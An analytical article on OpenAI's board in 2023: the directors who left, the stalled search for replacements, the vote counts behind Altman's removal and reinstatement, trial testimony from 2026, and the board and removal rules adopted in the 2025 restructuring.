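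McCauley and Toner both voted to remove Altman in November 2023, but so did D'Angelo and Sutskever, whom Loeber does not connect with the research centre. OpenAI also gave a shared interest in AI safety as one of its reasons for appointing Toner. The tie to Open Philanthropy is more troubling in relation to Anthropic, because Karnofsky was married to one of Anthropic's founders. According to Field and Lopatto (2026) in The Verge, Toner said at the trial that the board had discussed a merger with Anthropic after removing Altman, and that she had thought it "an option worth considering".

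### What the directors knew

In May 2026 the jury in Musk's lawsuit watched recorded testimony from Toner and McCauley. Both had voted to remove Altman, the chief executive, so they had an interest in justifying that decision. Both testified that the board was supposed to oversee the company but depended on Altman for information and did not trust what he provided.

McCauley said that the directors had "buckets of concerns" about Altman, including lies and resistance to oversight. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she testified. She also said that others at OpenAI had begun to copy his behaviour. By 2023 she doubted that the nonprofit board had any meaningful oversight of the for-profit business, and she expected the risks from AI to grow.

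Toner said that she learned of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, from screenshots on Twitter. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) reported that she was not surprised, because she was used to the board "not being very informed about things". She concluded that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role".

Accounts of this testimony differ slightly. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) supports the Twitter version and applies it to the whole board. But Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, quoting Business Insider, reports that Toner first heard of the release when an employee asked another director whether the board knew about it. Both could be true if the employee's question and the screenshots reached her at about the same time,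 and in either case she did not hear about it from Altman.

Zilis testified that the entire board "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) places this before the release, which would mean that the directors knew it was coming. Robertson and colleagues, however, describe a complaint that nobody had told the directors in advance.

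Toner's other examples concerned the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body that OpenAI and Microsoft had set up to review potentially risky models before release. According to Local News Matters, she testified that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without this body's approval. This appears to be the release in India that TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists among the warning signs that led OpenAI's board to dismiss Altman. Toner said the joint body's procedures had become "less slapdash" over time, but she still worried about its "fragility".

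She also said that OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo, an updated model, in November 2023 without a review by the joint safety board, and that Altman had told the directors it did not need one. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness for Musk, told the jury that if Altman's statement was false, a nonprofit board could not accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. But Schizer was answering a hypothetical question, and Altman's statement may have been true. Sutskever had raised the same matter with the outside directors in 2023. In a deposition two years later, he conceded that he had relied on a colleague's account and did not know whether the model had gone through the review.

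According to DW, Altman told the court that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". When asked whether he had misled people in business, he replied, "I do not think so". He also said he felt bad about the "misunderstandings" with the board.

### Toner's October 2023 paper

In October 2023 Toner and her co-authors published a paper on AI safety that angered Altman. They mentioned criticism of OpenAI over "jailbreaks", techniques for getting around a chatbot's safety rules. They also criticised the timing of ChatGPT's release, according to *Who is Helen Toner* (2024), a profile from The Guardian.

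Altman asked to speak to Toner, who testified that he was "concerned about the content of the paper" because the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition regulator, was investigating OpenAI. His concern was reasonable, since a regulator might give particular weight to criticism from one of the company's directors. But OpenAI had appointed Toner while she was an AI safety researcher, and had praised a similar paper when it did so. Her duty to the charity's mission could also require her to criticise the company that the charity controlled.

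Like Altman, fellow director Sutskever disapproved of the paper. He later testified that he had thought it close to "obviously inappropriate" for a board member and had at one point supported removing Toner or asking her to leave.

The dispute over the paper soon became a dispute about Altman's honesty. According to Field and Lopatto, he told Sutskever that another director had suggested Toner should resign, but that director said she never had. They do not name her, but McCauley was the only other woman on the board at the time.

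## Reid Hoffman, Will Hurd and the seats left empty in 2023

OpenAI started 2023 with nine directors and had six by October, when Altman and Toner fell out over her paper. Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd had left, and the remaining directors had not elected replacements.

### Reid Hoffman

Hoffman, who co-founded the professional network LinkedIn, had backed and advised OpenAI since 2015, according to Malay Mail. He joined the board in 2018. When OpenAI announced its capped-profit company in 2019, it named his charitable foundation among the first investors. He was a partner at the venture capital firm Greylock. He was also a director of Microsoft, so he sat on the boards of both parties to OpenAI's biggest deal.

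On 3 March 2023 Reid Hoffman announced that he was leaving OpenAI's board. Greylock was investing in companies that paid for OpenAI's software, such as Tome, which made a tool for generating presentations. In a post quoted by NECN, Hoffman wondered whether his seat might look as if it was "leading to differential economic advancement", meaning that people might suspect OpenAI of favouring companies he had invested in. He wrote that the board had avoided any conflicts so far. He stayed on Microsoft's board.

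Two days after Altman's removal in November, Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI’s board* (2023) gave a different account. It cited people familiar with the situation, who said that Altman had asked Hoffman to leave and was "adamant" about it. The issue seems to have been Inflection AI, a company Hoffman had co-founded that made a chatbot called Pi, though Semafor did not directly state Altman's reason. Hoffman played down his role at Inflection and told people that it existed largely to help his co-founder, Mustafa Suleyman. Hoffman declined to comment, and Altman did not respond.

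Both accounts could be true, since a director under pressure to leave can still choose what to say in public. Inflection was the more serious conflict because it competed with OpenAI, while Tome was only a customer. But Altman could not dismiss Hoffman on his own. Removal required the votes of five of the nine members, and there is no sign that they voted on it. OpenAI also did not treat all such conflicts alike, since D'Angelo kept his seat despite Quora's chatbot platform.

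Semafor's reporter thought OpenAI should have accepted Hoffman's conflict of interest. The reporter argued that Inflection's failure would hardly have affected Hoffman's wealth or reputation, so he had little reason to leak secrets or sabotage OpenAI, and that he had long experience of handling disputes between managers. The conflict was more serious than that, because a founder may want his company to win for reasons other than money, and he cannot forget what he has learned about a competitor's plans.

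The point about experience is stronger. A venture capitalist quoted in an article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation said the remaining directors were "not the business or operating leaders you would want". That was unfair to D'Angelo, given his career at Facebook and Quora, but none of the other outside directors had run a company of comparable size.

### Will Hurd

Will Hurd was a CIA officer before he served three terms in Congress as a Republican from Texas. When he joined the board in May 2021, OpenAI said it needed expertise in public policy as well as technology, and pointed to his work on a national AI strategy. He was the only one of the thirteen directors who had held elected office.

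Hurd left to run for president. Most accounts date his resignation to July 2023, but OpenAI gave 31 May in its tax return for that year. If the return is right, he left the board before he declared his candidacy on 22 June. The July date may come from a list of directors that OpenAI posted on its website that month.

US tax law bars charities like OpenAI Inc. from supporting or opposing candidates for public office, and a charity that does so can lose its tax exemption. A charity's directors may still campaign in their own names or run for office, as long as the charity does not endorse them or give them money, staff time or other help. OpenAI answered "No" on its 2023 tax return when asked whether it had taken part in any political campaign.

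So the ban did not require Hurd to resign, but he still had good reasons to. A presidential candidate has little time for other work, and voters would have expected him to take positions on AI regulation that could help or harm OpenAI. Any contact between the company and his campaign might also have looked like an endorsement. These reasons no longer applied after he ended his campaign on 9 October, more than five weeks before the vote on Altman. It is unclear whether anyone suggested that he return.

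### The dispute over replacements

Only the remaining directors could fill the empty seats, and they could not agree. According to Willison's summary, The New York Times reported that the board had been feuding for more than a year, partly over who should replace the directors who had left. The earliest date given for any of the three departures is January 2023, so the dispute over these seats must have been shorter, and the directors were already at odds when the seats became vacant.

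The Times also reported that the directors vetted four candidates for one of the seats without agreeing on any of them. In her 2025 biography of Altman, Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey identified two of the candidates. The board interviewed Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher at Open Philanthropy, but Hagey wrote that Altman and Brockman were largely responsible for stalling the process. Altman suggested candidates of his own, including Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb. Chesky told Hagey that the other directors said no because they assumed anyone Altman named would be loyal to him.

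Chesky was Altman's friend, so he was not a neutral witness to the other directors' motives. Their suspicion was also understandable if they already doubted what Altman told them. Altman had some grounds for caution too, because Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy and Cotra would have given the board a second director with close ties to it. Semafor's sources also said that Altman had been trying to add directors in the months before his removal, so he had not simply neglected the vacancies.

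After Hurd left, the board had three employees (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever) and three outsiders (D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner). If all six voted, electing a new director took four votes. Altman and Brockman needed two more votes, at least one from an outsider. The outsiders needed only one more, and with Sutskever's support they could have elected a safety researcher over Altman's objections. They may not have known they could count on him. He had doubts about Altman for about a year, but it is unclear how early he shared them.

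### Five votes of nine, four of six

The table shows how each departure in 2023 changed the number of members who had to sign a written consent to remove a director.

| Director | Last day on the 2023 tax return | Date in other accounts | Directors remaining | Signatures needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffman | 6 February | January (his LinkedIn profile) or 3 March (his announcement) | 8 | 5 |
| Zilis | 25 February | 23 March (Loeber) | 7 | 4 |
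| Hurd | 31 May | July | 6 | 4 |

The number of votes needed for a majority fell from five to four when the board shrank from eight directors to seven, which happened when Zilis left, according to the dates on the tax return. From then on, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner made up a majority, and they could have removed Altman even if Hurd had stayed. Electing one new director in the summer would not have protected Altman, because it would have brought the board back to seven, where four votes were still a majority. He would have needed two new directors who both supported him.

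On the nine-member board, the same four people would have needed a fifth signature from Hoffman, Zilis or Hurd to remove Altman. Semafor suggested that Hoffman might have had enough stature to stop the removal. Sutskever seems to have expected resistance. In his 2025 deposition, he said he had been waiting for a majority of the board not to be obviously friendly with Altman, and that this happened after several directors left.

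This is good evidence that the departures affected when Sutskever acted. It does not prove that the absent directors would have protected Altman, because the four would have needed to persuade only one of them. Zilis considered Altman a friend but had doubts about his candour. Hurd's view of Altman is not publicly known. Sutskever's evidence might have changed Hoffman's mind.

A larger board would also have made secrecy harder. The four would have had to approach someone whose loyalties they did not know, and that person could have warned Altman. Altman could then have lobbied the other directors, or asked investors and employees to intervene before the vote instead of after it.

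If Semafor is right about Hoffman, Altman helped bring this about by pushing him out. Hoffman's departure removed one of the people who might have refused to sign, though it did not by itself lower the number of signatures needed, since five is a majority of both eight and nine.

### The lost majority

At the end of 2022, OpenAI had nine directors and counted the six who were not employees as independent. Two of the six, Zilis and Hurd, were paid that year by organisations related to the nonprofit.

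Altman's statement to the Senate on 16 May 2023 that the board "remains majority independent" was true. Hoffman and Zilis had left, but Hurd, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner still outnumbered the three employees. That majority ended when Hurd left, which was 15 days later according to the tax return, or about two months later if he stayed until July.

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, call Altman an independent director because he held no financial interest in the company. By that definition, at least four of the six directors were independent, so the board kept its independent majority. But one of the main purposes of independent directors is to supervise the chief executive, and Altman could hardly supervise himself, even without shares.

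With three seats each, the outsiders could no longer outvote the employees. They could act against Altman only because Sutskever, an employee, sided with them.

### The vote of November 2023

Sutskever testified at the 2026 trial that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the directors that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying", according to RTÉ's *OpenAI chief Altman to take stand in Elon Musk trial* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports only that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year. In both accounts, his doubts went back to late 2022, when the board still had nine members.

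At noon on 17 November 2023, Altman joined a video call with every director except Brockman. They told him he was no longer chief executive or a director. They said in a public statement that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board.

Accounts of Brockman's departure differ. Fried and Reiter write that he resigned in protest, but also cite a report that the other directors first removed him from the board. The article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation also describes a decision to remove him, and Brockman said the board had acted without his knowledge.

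If Brockman is right, the four probably used a written consent, which they could sign without telling him. The tax return lists both Altman and Brockman as directors until 19 November, but the board's own announcement on 17 November is better evidence of when Altman lost his seat.

Microsoft learned of the decision only moments before the public did. Microsoft and other investors pressed for Altman's return, and OpenAI's senior managers negotiated with the board to reinstate him. One of them, Jason Kwon, told the directors that their duty could not be to let the company die. A director replied that destroying the company "could be consistent with the board's mission". That was a defensible reading of a charity director's duty, but it gave employees and investors little reason to accept the decision. On 19 November the board appointed Emmett Shear, the former chief executive of the streaming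 site Twitch, as interim chief executive.

By the next day, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 750 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman, Fortune reported. Fried and Reiter put the number of employees at 770. Microsoft had offered to hire Altman and Brockman, and the employees said they would follow them. Sutskever signed the letter and said publicly he regretted his part in the removal.

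After Sutskever changed sides, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner still held three of the four remaining board seats and could even have removed him by written consent. They gave way because the company might have lost almost all its employees, which their votes could not prevent.

On 22 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive and that every director except D'Angelo would leave. According to the tax return, Sutskever, McCauley and Toner stayed until 29 November, when Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair and the economist Lawrence Summers joined. OpenAI counted all three members of the new board as independent. Microsoft gained the right to appoint an observer.

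Fried and Reiter argue that Altman's removal failed on the directors' own terms. They compare OpenAI with the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors tried to stop its sales in Israel. That dispute harmed Ben & Jerry's owner, Unilever, and ended with an Israeli company gaining the permanent right to sell the ice cream there. Fried and Reiter say OpenAI's directors nearly wiped out the investors, yet Altman kept his job. They count Sutskever and the technology chief, Mira Murati, among the more safety-minded researchers, and both later left and started competing companies.

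The comparison works best if the directors removed Altman to make OpenAI safer. But they publicly accused him of a lack of candour, and Toner and McCauley later testified that they could not trust the information he gave them. Fried and Reiter describe safety as only part of the motive, and say the crisis may only have hastened the departures of Sutskever and Murati. Whether the directors acted over safety or candour, they did not achieve what they wanted, since Altman returned and most of them lost their seats.

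### The board and the removal rule since 2025

D'Angelo was the only director who served through the crisis without a break. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, after an independent review. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the review found a breakdown in trust.

OpenAI reorganised its business again on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, no longer directly manages the business, which is now a public benefit corporation with its own board. According to Not for Private Gain, only the nonprofit can appoint the company's directors, but it is not the only party that can remove them. A later report by Not for Private Gain (2026) describes the same powers.

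Dismissing the chief executive reportedly requires the votes of two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors. Shopifreaks, a trade newsletter, traces this rule to court documents containing an analysis by David Schizer, Musk's paid expert witness. Musk's side wanted Altman removed, so Schizer had a reason to stress how well protected Altman was.

The newsletter also reports that the company had eight directors, seven of them with votes, and that Schizer concluded Altman would need the support of only two other directors to keep his job. This conclusion does not fit the rule as reported. If all seven voters are non-employee directors, dismissing him takes five votes, so he needs three supporters. If Altman is one of the seven and the other six are the non-employee directors, dismissing him takes four votes, so he again needs three supporters. Two would be enough only if his own vote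 also counted.

The new rule requires more than a simple majority, but it also excludes employees. On the board of November 2023, only D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner were not employees. Under a rule like this one, any two of them could have dismissed Altman as chief executive without Sutskever's vote.

Fried and Reiter argue that the 2025 structure largely reproduces the old one, so the nonprofit's directors could still override investors and damage both the company and the mission. The nonprofit's power to remove company directors supports their view, because if those directors refused to dismiss a chief executive, the nonprofit could replace them with people who would. In 2023, the four directors had a similar option, since they could first change the board's membership and then dismiss Altman.
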